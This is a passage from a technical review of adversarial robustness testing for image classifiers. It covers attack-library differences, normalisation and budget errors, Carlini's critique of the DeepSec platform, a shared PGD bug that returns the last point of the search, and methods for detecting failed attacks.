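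The model seemed more than twice as robust under Foolbox's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack as under the torchattacks version. ART's version took about 16 times as long as the torchattacks version on every model, and needed more than eleven minutes for 50 images on the slowest model. ART's step-size search may explain part of the extra time, since each search can require several passes through the model.

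None of the three figures is a good measure of robustness. The attack can change an image by any amount, so it should succeed on every image. The 14% left by torchattacks is therefore seven images on which the attack failed, and the 32% left by Foolbox is sixteen.

The average size of the change was 0.41 for Foolbox, 0.61 for torchattacks and 0.71 for ART, but these averages don't show which version is best either. Foolbox's may be low partly because its attack failed on the images that need the largest changes. A fairer test would set an L2 budget, such as 0.5, and count the images on which each version fools the model within that budget.

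### A budget on the wrong scale

Most image classifiers don't work on raw pixel values. They first normalise each value $x$ by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Many programs normalise images while loading them. If the evaluator passes these images to an attack, the attack applies ε to the normalised image $z$ instead of the original image $x$. This is probably the most common configuration error in robustness testing, and it produces no error message.

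Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the size of a change, but dividing by the standard deviation does. A change of $\Delta z$ in the normalised value corresponds to a change of $\sigma \Delta z$ in the pixel. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and ε = 8/255, the largest change in pixel space is

$$0.25 \times \frac{8}{255} = \frac{2}{255}.$$

The attack has used a quarter of its budget. To allow the full 8/255 in pixel space, the evaluator would have to set ε to 32/255 on the normalised scale. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, each channel needs its own ε.

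For example, an attack with a budget of ε = 0.2 could reduce the earlier linear classifier's score from 0.9 to −0.3 and change its answer. If the evaluator normalises the inputs with a standard deviation of 0.25 and then applies the same ε, each input changes by only 0.05 on its original scale. The score then falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, so the classifier looks robust.

Clipping causes a second problem. An attack that expects pixels will reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, valid normalised values run from −2 to 2, so clipping removes three quarters of the range:

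| Original pixel | Normalised | After clipping to [0, 1] | Back in pixel space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.75 |

Clipping changes the dark pixel by 0.3, or about 76/255, before the attack takes a useful step. Changes this far outside the budget can fool the model and make it look less robust than it is, while the shrunken ε makes it look more robust. When both happen in the same run, the measured accuracy could be too high or too low, so it is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy.

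The solution in both libraries is to give the attack ordinary pixels and make normalisation part of the model. ART has a setting for this in its wrapper. `preprocessing` takes the number to subtract and the number to divide by, and `clip_values` gives the valid range before normalisation:

```python
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=net, loss=nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10,
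    clip_values=(0, 1), preprocessing=(0.5, 0.25))

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    classifier, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255, max_iter=20)
x_adv = attack.generate(x)
```

The default for `preprocessing` is (0, 1), which changes nothing, so users who forget it get no normalisation at all.

Kim's advice for torchattacks is to add normalisation as the model's first layer:

```python
class Normalise(nn.Module):
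    def forward(self, x):
        return (x - 0.5) / 0.25

model = nn.Sequential(Normalise(), net)
attack = torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=8/255, alpha=2/255, steps=20)
x_adv = attack(x, y)
```

In both examples `x` holds pixel values from 0 to 1. The user must also remove the normalisation from the code that loads the images, or they will be normalised twice. That mistake usually reduces the model's accuracy on normal images, so it is easier to notice than applying ε after normalisation, which leaves that accuracy unchanged.

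Users who want to keep their normalised images can instead call `set_normalization_used` in torchattacks with the mean and standard deviation. The attack then converts the images back to the range from 0 to 1 before it runs. In *set_normalization_used*, the GitHub user talrub (2024) asked why this was necessary for a model trained on normalised MNIST digits. A contributor replied that the library's algorithms expect inputs between 0 and 1, but this didn't clear up the confusion. The more important reason is that normalisation changes what the perturbation budget ε means. MNIST's standard deviation is about 0.31, so an ε of 0.3 on normalised digits allows a change of only about 0.09 in the actual pixels.

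An evaluator can find this error by converting the adversarial images back to pixels and measuring the largest change, which should be close to ε for PGD with enough steps. The check at a budget of 0.5 can also reveal the error. Accuracy should be no better than chance at that budget, but 0.5 on the normalised scale is only 0.125 in pixels, so a robust model may still do well. With bounds of 0 and 1, Foolbox's input range check would reject most normalised images because they contain negative values.

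### Maintenance in 2026

In mid-2026, ART's latest release was still 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. ART had 27,716 downloads in a month, about twice as many as Foolbox, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Owotogbe and colleagues classified ART as active on 21 January 2026, which required at least one change to its main code in the previous 180 days. Only five of the 28 robustness tools they studied were active. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dated the last update to 12 December 2025 and showed nothing newer 180 days later, so by June 2026 ART was about to lose its active status.

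ART's many features take a long time to maintain. Owotogbe and colleagues found that its developers took an average of 173 days to close an issue, compared with 80 for CleverHans, although ART's average covers 903 issues and a much larger library. The developers have also begun to remove old code, and version 1.20.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with any attacks that existed only for those frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Repeating an older evaluation that used one of those attacks will require an earlier release.

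The current release also has a security flaw, which releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists as critical. An ART component for the machine learning platform Kubeflow loads model files without restricting their contents, so a malicious file could run code on the evaluator's computer. Users who load untrusted models through that component are at risk, but the flaw doesn't affect the attacks or their results.

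Owotogbe and colleagues classified torchattacks as inactive, with its last code changes in 2023. In May 2026 the Arch User Repository's *python-torchattacks* (2023), a package page for Arch Linux, still offered version 3.5.1. Torchattacks depends on a single framework and its attacks are short, so users can fairly easily read and correct the code for the one they need. Someone who relies on ART for object detection or poisoning would have much more to maintain if its developers stopped working on it.

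## DeepSec: attacks rewritten without checking them against existing code

By 2019, several libraries offered attack code that other researchers had used and corrected. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) instead wrote their own versions for DeepSec, a PyTorch platform for comparing attacks and defences. Their paper, *DEEPSEC*, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Nicholas Carlini, a main contributor to CleverHans, examined four of the platform's attacks and one of its defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. He also objected to the design of the experiments, which would have produced misleading results even with perfect code.

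### What DeepSec set out to measure

Ling and colleagues wanted to test a wide range of defences against a wide range of attacks in one consistent setting. NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, the project's page at Zhejiang University, lists 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences. An evaluation has four steps, according to the README:

1. Train an undefended network for each dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and pick clean images at random.
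2. Run every attack on the undefended network and save the resulting images.
3. Apply each defence to produce a defended network.
4. Show the saved images to the defended networks and measure how many they classify correctly.

DeepSec's main conclusion was that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019) calls this false in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*. He had already raised his objections as issues in DeepSec's GitHub repository, where Ling and colleagues answered several of them. In one of these threads, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), they restated the more specific findings that most defences could resist some attacks but none could resist all of them, and that defences that retrain the network usually did better than those that don't.

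### Faults in the code

Carlini noticed that several attacks on the undefended MNIST network succeeded less often than they should have. All of these attacks use ε = 0.3 except JSMA, which is allowed to change up to 10% of the pixels.

| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere | Where the higher figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's re-implementation, same network |
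| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans, same network |
| Basic Iterative Method | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The first two comparisons are stronger evidence because only the attack code differed. The other two compare different networks, which could account for part of the gap. Still, an undefended MNIST network should have almost no resistance to PGD at this budget.

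Ling and colleagues did not report how much their results varied. When Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The 66% from the re-implementation is almost five standard deviations above that average, so chance can't explain the gap. The variation also undermines comparisons between attacks. If two attacks each vary this much and the evaluator runs each once, their success rates must differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the 5% level.

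The variation is odd because FGSM makes no random choices, so repeated runs on the same network and images should give identical results. Drawing 1,000 new images for each run would add a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Dropout in a network left in training mode could cause larger swings, but Carlini doesn't identify the cause.

Ling and colleagues could have caught the weak FGSM before publication. CleverHans then supported only TensorFlow, but Carlini describes a way around this in an early draft of the critique:

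1. Copy the weights of DeepSec's PyTorch network into a TensorFlow network.
2. Check that the two networks give the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image.
3. Run the CleverHans attack on the TensorFlow copy.
4. Show the resulting images to the original PyTorch network.

The last step matters most because if the images fool the original network too, an error in copying it can't be the reason CleverHans did better. Foolbox, which already worked with PyTorch, would have made this check even easier.

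Adapting a reference implementation isn't enough either. DeepSec's JSMA code was based on the CleverHans version, but when Carlini gave both programs a solid black image and the same target labels, they returned substantially different adversarial examples. Comparing their outputs on that one image would have revealed that the adaptation had changed the attack.

### A weakened defence

Carlini also checked DeepSec's version of PGD adversarial training, the defence of Mądry and colleagues, and found three departures from the original. DeepSec trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images instead of adversarial images alone. It used a much smaller network than Mądry and colleagues recommend. It also trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with 83 for the original MNIST network. DeepSec's version performed worse than a simpler form of adversarial training, which contradicts earlier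 results.

In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019), Ling and colleagues admitted that they had "carelessly" mixed clean and adversarial images and promised to correct the code. They doubted that the mistake had weakened the defence, because a clean image is also within the budget. That is true, but the defence works by training on the most damaging images PGD can find, and a clean image is usually one of the easiest in the budget. In the same thread, Aleksander Mądry cited his group's finding that mixing makes networks less robust.

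Ling and colleagues defended the other two choices, giving every defence the same network and training schedule, because they thought tuning each one separately would be unfair. Mądry agreed that this could be a valid comparison, but only if the evaluator retunes the defence's remaining settings, such as those of PGD, for the smaller network and shorter training. Mądry had an obvious interest in how his own defence ranked, but the objection seems right. DeepSec's experiment might show which defence works best in a small, briefly trained network, but not that PGD adversarial training is weaker in general, especially since Mądry and colleagues had presented the need for a larger network as one of their main findings.

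### Attacks that never saw the defence

DeepSec's most serious design fault was that it never ran its attacks on the defended networks. It generated all the adversarial examples on the undefended network in step 2 and only replayed them on the defended networks in step 4. This measures transfer, or how often an image made to fool one network also fools another. An attacker with access to the defended network would compute new images for it, and those could succeed where the replayed ones fail.

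Ling and colleagues answered in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019) that their paper had stated this limit. The paper considered an attacker who knows everything about the original network but isn't aware of any defence, which they called a "non-adaptive and white-box" setting. They also argued that an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill, and that nobody can prove a particular one is the best.

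The second argument describes a real problem, but it doesn't justify replaying old images. An evaluator can run ordinary PGD on a defended network without adapting the attack, which would have been a non-adaptive, white-box test in the usual sense. Ling and colleagues said that DeepSec could already do this for most of the defences if the user replaced the undefended model file with a defended one. If so, the existing code could have run a much better experiment, though defences that mask gradients would still have needed adaptive attacks.

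Carlini accepted that studying transfer has some value, but wanted the paper to state the restriction in its abstract and conclusions as well as in its second section. By mid-March 2019, two months before the conference, a speaker at NDSS, another security conference, had already quoted the DeepSec paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting. According to Carlini, most of the defences in the study have 0% robust accuracy against the best known attacks.

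### 134 images against 1,000

DeepSec also filtered the saved images it replayed against each defence, counting only those that had fooled the undefended network, so the set of images differed from attack to attack.

The effect is clearest for two related targeted attacks. LLC takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely, and ILLC takes many small steps towards it. ILLC is much stronger, as one would expect. On CIFAR-10, however, LLC seemed to do far more damage to the network with PGD adversarial training:

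| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images that fooled the undefended network | 134 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that also fooled the defended network | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Number that fooled both networks | 52 | 163 |

LLC's 38.8% is a share of 134 images and ILLC's 16.3% is a share of 1,000, so ILLC produced about three times as many images that fooled both networks. The 134 images are also a biased sample. LLC is a weak attack, so the few images on which it succeeded may be unusually easy to misclassify, even for a defended network.

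LLC's success rate against the defended network was at least 5.2% (52 of 1,000 images). Ling and colleagues did not report how that network classified the other 866 images, and some may have fooled it despite failing on the undefended one. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the defended network, starting from the same 1,000 clean images, and count every result.

Ling and colleagues replied in *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (Carlini, 2019) that the figures in the defence table describe how well defences withstand successful adversarial examples, and that another table in their paper compares the attacks on the undefended network. In that table, ILLC is clearly the stronger attack. Carlini agreed with this reading but expected people to misread the defence table anyway, because it is the only one with results for both attacks on defended networks. Its average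 column makes LLC look stronger, with an average accuracy across the defences of 39.4% under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC.

### Averages over attacks

Ling and colleagues ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks. NAT, a simpler form of adversarial training than that of Mądry and colleagues, ranked first on CIFAR-10. Carlini objected to the averaging because an attacker doesn't choose an attack at random.

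Suppose an evaluator tests two defences with ten attacks. The first defence keeps 90% accuracy against nine of them and 0% against the tenth, for an average of 81%. The second keeps 60% against all ten. The first has the better average, but anyone who uses the tenth attack will fool it every time. If the evaluator adds ten more weak attacks that each leave the first defence at 90%, its average rises to 85.5% without any change to the model. Combining the attacks image by image, as Foolbox's developers recommend, avoids this problem because an extra attack can then lower the score but never raise it.

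DeepSec's averages also combined different threat models. About 50% of the weight went to L∞ attacks, 45% to L2 attacks and 5% to L0 attacks, because of how many attacks of each kind the platform contained. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random with those odds, and then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time, though nobody would attack a system this way.

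In their reply, Ling and colleagues agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee, but said that practical security is often relative. For example, people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, even though neither is safe from every attack. Ling and colleagues wanted to tell readers which defences were "statistically more secure".

A statistical ranking like this could be useful if the test's mix of attacks resembled the mix that real systems face. DeepSec's mix depended only on which published attacks Ling and colleagues had chosen to implement. Carlini pointed out that worst-case accuracy can also rank imperfect defences. For example, neither PixelDefend, which cleans up each image before classifying it, nor the network of Mądry and colleagues is secure, but on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, PixelDefend keeps 9% accuracy and the network keeps about 45%.

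### Defences judged outside their claims

Ling and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 defences at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times the usual 0.031. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only in L∞ and only up to 0.031, but DeepSec also tested their defence with attacks designed for other norms. DeepSec scored each attack on several kinds of distance, although each attack minimises only one.

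The developers said in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (Carlini, 2019) that the field had no standard perturbation budget, and that the original FGSM paper had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini answered that the FGSM paper used large steps to study how networks respond to them, not to test a defence, and listed several CIFAR-10 papers that used 8/255 (about 0.031) or less. Some papers included larger budgets, but only as part of a range. Testing only at 0.1 can make a defence that works well at 0.031 look no better than one that never worked.

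One experiment used budgets of up to 0.6, which is more than an attacker needs to turn any image plain grey. On MNIST, the attack did worse at 0.6 than at 0.2, which is a sign of a weak attack. Ling and colleagues explained that this was a simple test of detectors, which try to flag adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. They had used FGSM at several budgets and concluded only that there was no clear relationship between the size of a change and how easy it is to detect. But FGSM always uses the full budget, even where a smaller change would work better, so the lack of a clear relationship may be a property of FGSM. A stronger attack could have used the larger budget to make images that were harder to detect.

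### What changed after the critique

Carlini opened the GitHub issues on 26 February 2019 and presented the critique as a poster at the same conference where the DeepSec paper appeared. He recommended that nobody use DeepSec to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that all its remaining attacks and defences were correct, and advised readers to disregard the main results tables except as evidence about transfer. He had checked only five of the 29 components, so the critique doesn't establish how many of the others were faulty.

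Some of the advice came too late for Ling and colleagues, because Carlini and colleagues published their evaluation guidelines in February 2019, after the DeepSec repository had opened. But Ling and colleagues could still have checked their results for the main attacks against the success rates in the original papers, and their code against CleverHans, which had working versions of every attack and defence that Carlini checked.

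DeepSec's code last changed on 21 May 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, which also shows 15 open issues. Ling and colleagues write in the README that they restructured all the code for "better readability and adaptability", but they don't list any corrected errors there, not even the mixed training images they had promised to fix. DeepSec has no numbered releases on GitHub, and its project page still offers "Version 0.0". Papers that used DeepSec therefore have no version number to cite, so readers can't easily tell whether the results came from the code that Carlini tested or from the restructured code.

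## One error in four libraries, and tests that detect failed attacks

Comparing DeepSec's attacks with CleverHans's would have exposed several faulty ones before publication. But a comparison can't reveal an error that both programs contain, and Pintor and colleagues found one shared by the four main libraries. The PGD attacks in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and torchattacks 3.2.6 all returned the last point of the search, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one didn't. CleverHans and ART each had separate PGD code for three frameworks, so the error was in eight files.

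Suppose an evaluator runs PGD on 1,000 images that a model classifies correctly. The model misclassifies 300 of the images that the attack returns. For 50 others, the search passed through an adversarial example but ended at a point that the model classifies correctly. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 70%, although the attack found adversarial examples for 350 images, which puts robust accuracy at no more than 65%.

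### How PGD loses an adversarial example

PGD follows the loss without checking the model's answer along the way. Its steps have a fixed size, so it can jump past a good point and back again. For example, in an attack that changes a single pixel, the loss might peak at a change of 0.022, and the model might err for any change between 0.012 and 0.032. A search that starts at 0.01 with steps of 0.02 moves to 0.03, where the slope points back, so it keeps alternating between the two points. After 39 steps it outputs 0.03, which fools the model, but after 40 steps it outputs 0.01, which doesn't.

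According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), L∞ PGD often enters loops like this on images where no adversarial example can be found, so an evaluator can save time by stopping a run once it repeats.

Smaller steps don't fully solve the problem, because a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Suppose a model with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 40% and the others 45% and 15%. It misclassifies the image, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. If a change to the image makes the probabilities 36%, 32% and 32%, the loss rises to 1.02, but the model's answer is right again. PGD would make that change because it increases the loss.

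A corrected attack therefore has to record the model's answer at every step. In PyTorch, the loop could look like this, with `project` standing for the usual clipping to the budget and to valid pixel values:

```python
best = adv.clone()
found = torch.zeros_like(labels, dtype=torch.bool)

for i in range(steps + 1):
    adv.requires_grad_(True)
    scores = model(adv)
    fooled = scores.argmax(dim=1) != labels
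    found = found | fooled
    keep = fooled | ~found
    best[keep] = adv[keep].detach()
    if i < steps:
        grad = torch.autograd.grad(loss_fn(scores, labels), adv)[0]
        adv = project(adv.detach() + alpha * grad.sign())
```

For each image, `best` ends up holding the last point that fooled the model, or the final point if none did. PGD already runs the model at every step to get the gradient, so the correction adds only one forward pass, for the final point.

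If the model makes random choices, the evaluator also has to confirm each success. Suppose a model misclassifies an image 10% of the time. Over ten steps, it has a 65% chance of misclassifying it at least once, even if the attack achieves nothing. Running the returned image through the model several more times would show whether the success was luck.

### Which libraries still have the error

The latest release of CleverHans is still 4.0.0, which has the error. Torchattacks has it too. The PGD code in its online documentation computes the class scores at every step but uses them only for the loss, and it returns the final images.

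Versions 1 and 2 of Foolbox stored the best adversarial example found so far, but the version 3 rewrite dropped this storage and introduced the error. *Gradient-based attacks*, a page of Foolbox's older documentation, also describes a setting that ends a run as soon as it finds an adversarial example. SecML-Torch, another PyTorch library, can run PGD through Foolbox or with its own code. Its tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* lists keeping the best point instead of the last as one advantage of the library's own code. The tutorial's example model kept 100% robust accuracy against PGD run through Foolbox, though the model's noisy gradients may account for much of that.

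HEART is the US defence department's selection of ART tools. Its guide *Projected Gradient Descent* lists ending on a point that isn't adversarial as one reason PGD fails, and recommends returning the best point on the path instead.

An evaluation should determine whether any adversarial example exists within the budget, so it is wrong to return the last point and discard an adversarial example found earlier. Pintor and colleagues, who include Nicholas Carlini, a main contributor to CleverHans, call this an implementation error. They want researchers to retest every defence that they evaluated with this code. Returning the last point is still consistent with Mądry and colleagues' formula, which defines how to get from one point to the next but not which point to return. It may even be the better choice for adversarial training, which needs images with a high loss.

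The retests would probably matter most for defences with a jagged or random loss. Pintor and colleagues found no lost adversarial examples on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, but PGD lost them on 23% of images for one defence and 33% for another. An attack on a Windows malware detector had the same fault on 12% of the programs tested.

### PGD's default settings

The libraries also have different default settings for PGD. The table gives those for L∞ attacks, taken from torchattacks' code, Foolbox's manual and IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*, which reproduces CleverHans's PyTorch function.

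| | Steps | Step size | Random start | Loss | Point returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchattacks | 10 | 2/255 | Yes | Cross-entropy | Last |
| Foolbox 3.3.3 | 40 | ε/30 | Yes | Cross-entropy | Last |
| CleverHans 4.0.0 | User must choose | User must choose | Yes | Cross-entropy | Last |

ART takes the loss function from the model's wrapper, so the same PGD call can maximise different losses for different users.

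With a budget of 8/255, both sets of defaults can cover the whole budget. But unlike Foolbox's, the torchattacks step size doesn't change with the budget. If the user raises ε to 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, and changes nothing else, ten steps of 2/255 cover only 0.078, about a quarter of the budget.

Both defaults also use very few steps for a careful evaluation. *Stop Walking in Circles!* puts the long-standing recommendation at 1,000 steps or more. Running 1,000 steps on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 10 million forward and backward passes, compared with 100,000 for the torchattacks default. The defaults are reasonable for a quick test or inside a training loop, but not for a final robustness figure.

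### Six ways for an attack to fail

Pintor and colleagues mainly aimed to detect failed attacks automatically. They describe six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, each with a suggested fix and an indicator that a program can compute. The evaluator goes through them in a fixed order. The first two checks test the gradient on ten random images before the full attack runs, since there is little point in attacking thousands of images with a useless gradient.

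The "unavailable gradients" indicator fires if the gradient is zero or computing it returns an error. The fix is to use BPDA or remove whatever numerical problem causes the zeros. This check would almost certainly have caught the problem with Brendel and Bethge's saturated network.

The "unstable predictions" indicator looks for a loss that jumps around. The program measures the loss $L_0$ at the original image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_{100}$ at 100 random points very close to it, then computes

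$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

The indicator fires if $V$ is at least 10%, which means that a tiny random change shifts the loss by a tenth or more on average. Among the nine models in the main experiment, $V$ averaged 41% and 100% for the two with unstable losses and at most about 3% for the other seven, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The fix is EoT. If the model is deterministic but has a jagged loss, the evaluator can average over small random changes to the image instead of over the model's randomness.

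Once the gradients are usable, the evaluator runs the attack on every image and checks three more indicators. One of these, "silent success", is the error in the four libraries, where the attack finds a point that fools the model but returns a later one that doesn't. Users can fix this without editing the library by wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point.

"Incomplete optimisation" means that the loss was still improving when the attack stopped. Let $B_t$ be the highest loss reached by step $t$ of an $n$-step attack. The indicator fires if

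$$D = \frac{B_n - B_{n-10}}{B_n - B_0}$$

is at least 1%. If the loss started at 1.0, had reached 4.8 ten steps before the end and finished at 5.0, then $D$ is 0.2 divided by 4.0, or 5%, and the evaluator should use more steps or larger ones. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole attack, so $D$ is always 100% if the loss improves at all. The default PGD in torchattacks will therefore set off this indicator on almost any model. That is a fair warning about such a short attack, but it doesn't prove that more steps would lower the robust accuracy.

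The "transfer failure" indicator applies when the attack runs on a stand-in for the real model, such as a copy without its input filter. It is triggered if an adversarial image fools the stand-in but not the real model. The evaluator then has to write an attack that accounts for the whole defence, which is difficult to automate.

If none of these indicators fires and the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the limit on the size of the change and tries again on ten images. This is the unbounded attack from the 2019 guidelines. If it fails too, the search is getting stuck, and the evaluator needs a different loss function, which again has to be chosen by hand.

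### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. One of these, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss discontinuous. Input transformations randomly shift or distort each image before the network classifies it. Ensemble diversity combines several networks trained to differ from one another. Turning a Weakness into a Strength detects adversarial images by how easily small changes alter the model's answer, and deep neural rejection adds a "reject" class.

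| Defence | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under corrected attack | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Loss computed from logits |
| k-WTA | 67% | 9% | EoT, best point returned, more steps |
| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | EoT, best point returned, more steps |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 100 steps instead of 10 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% | Sign of the gradient used, 100 steps instead of 50 |
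| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | BPDA, attack on the complete model |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | More steps, loss that avoids the reject class |

The ensemble diversity result came purely from the attack's configuration. The original attack took ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. Even if every step had gone in the same direction, the attack would have moved only 0.030, just short of the budget. Raising the number of steps to 100 let the attack fool the model on every image.

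Turning a Weakness into a Strength tested its defense with too few attack steps and with its own PGD implementation, which multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign. If a gradient entry is 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, the pixel moves by only 0.00001 per step, and 50 such steps cover less than 2% of the budget. The original attack on deep neural rejection also used the raw gradient.

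For distillation and JPEG compression, the main mistake was in the design of the attack. The attack on the distilled network used probabilities instead of logits, so its gradient vanished. Pintor and colleagues give the budget for this test as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. If the budget was 0.5, no working attack could have produced the original 95%. In the JPEG test, the original attack targeted a network without the compression step, and many of the resulting images didn't fool the complete model.

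Several errors together inflated the accuracy measured in the k-WTA test. The attack had lost adversarial examples on 23 of the 100 images, so returning the best point would by itself have reduced the measured accuracy from 67% to about 44%. The rest of the drop to 9% came from EoT and more steps. In slides on an earlier version of the experiments, Pintor (2021) reports the effect of each correction separately. Accuracy on k-WTA fell from 58% to 36% after the code fix and to 6% after a change to the loss. For ensemble diversity, the code fix reduced accuracy only from 38% to 36%, and better settings reduced it to 9%. The last-point error therefore caused a large part of the inflation for k-WTA but very little of it for ensemble diversity.

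For input transformations, PGD found and then lost adversarial examples on 33 images, while the model seemed robust on 32. The counts presumably differ because the model makes random choices, which can change its answer between runs. Nearly every image that seemed robust had fooled the model at some point during the attack, although some of those successes may have been due to chance. EoT makes the corrected result of 0% more convincing.

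With only 100 images, a measured accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, far too small to explain drops this large. A more serious limitation is that Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that other researchers had already broken. The experiment therefore shows that the indicators can recognise known mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. Neither of the two control models, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, set off any indicator, but two models provide little evidence of how often the indicators give false alarms.

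The corrected attack on k-WTA still triggered two of the indicators on some images, so even 9% may be too high. Auto-PGD left k-WTA with 28% accuracy at best and JPEG compression with 51%. Auto-PGD adjusts its steps well but can't work around a jagged loss or attack a component that has no gradient.

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six newer defences, five of them from RobustBench. The unbounded version failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems a little strong. An unbounded attack should never fail, so the search clearly gets stuck, but the experiment doesn't show how much a better attack would lower the robust accuracy.

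### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails on an ordinary model, the evaluator can't tell whether there was an adversarial example to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solve this by changing the model so that one certainly exists, then checking that the attack finds it. Their lead author is the Roland Zimmermann who publishes Foolbox's releases. For most defences, the test works as follows for each image:

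1. Create 999 random variations of the image that stay inside the budget, and one at a corner of it, where every pixel has changed by the full ε. Leave a gap of 5% of ε between the corner and the rest.
2. Run the original image and all the variations through the network without its last layer, and save the outputs, known as features.
3. Train a new last layer that answers "0" for the original and the 999 inner variations, and "1" for the corner. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
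4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original model's.
5. Attack the new model with the same code and settings as in the original evaluation.

The corner image is an adversarial example by construction, since it lies within the budget and changes the model's prediction. The rest of the network stays the same, so a feature that masks gradients in the original model will probably mask them in the modified one too. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

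Passing the test means very little if random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, so Zimmermann and colleagues compare the attack with 400 random guesses per image. They can make the test harder by adding more inner variations or by moving the decision boundary closer to the corner image, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to hit. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, it fails the test.

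The original PGD attack left one defence with 32.3% robust accuracy, Auto-PGD left it with 8.2% and FAB with 0.7%. As the test got harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer of the planted examples, while FAB still found all of them.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Two of these defences had never been broken. The first, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation in training mode, the error that Foolbox's PyTorch wrapper warns about. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

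The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, tries to detect adversarial images, so an attack has to fool the classifier and avoid the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test for such defences. In the regular version, the detector doesn't flag the planted image. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely flags anything, so in the inverted version the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. The original attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

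Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy even with ten times as many inner variations. In the other, the attack used the model's own prediction as the label, which is the default in CleverHans and can cause the attack to correct a model's mistakes. The planted test can't detect this error because the new model is always right about the original image, so its prediction matches the true label.

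An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence. Improved attacks had lowered the thirteen defences' robust accuracy, but four of these attacks scored below 95% on the test. The four found enough adversarial examples to refute the published claims, though a stronger attack might find more. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a high robustness figure, but it doesn't show that the adversarial examples already found are invalid.

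Passing the planted test doesn't prove that a defence is robust either, because the original model may have adversarial examples that are much harder to find than the planted one. The same is true when none of Pintor and colleagues' indicators fires. The two methods are useful together because the planted test works for any kind of attack and the indicators help explain why a gradient-based attack failed. The planted test needs changes for models whose last layer isn't linear, such as those that classify an image by its nearest neighbours.

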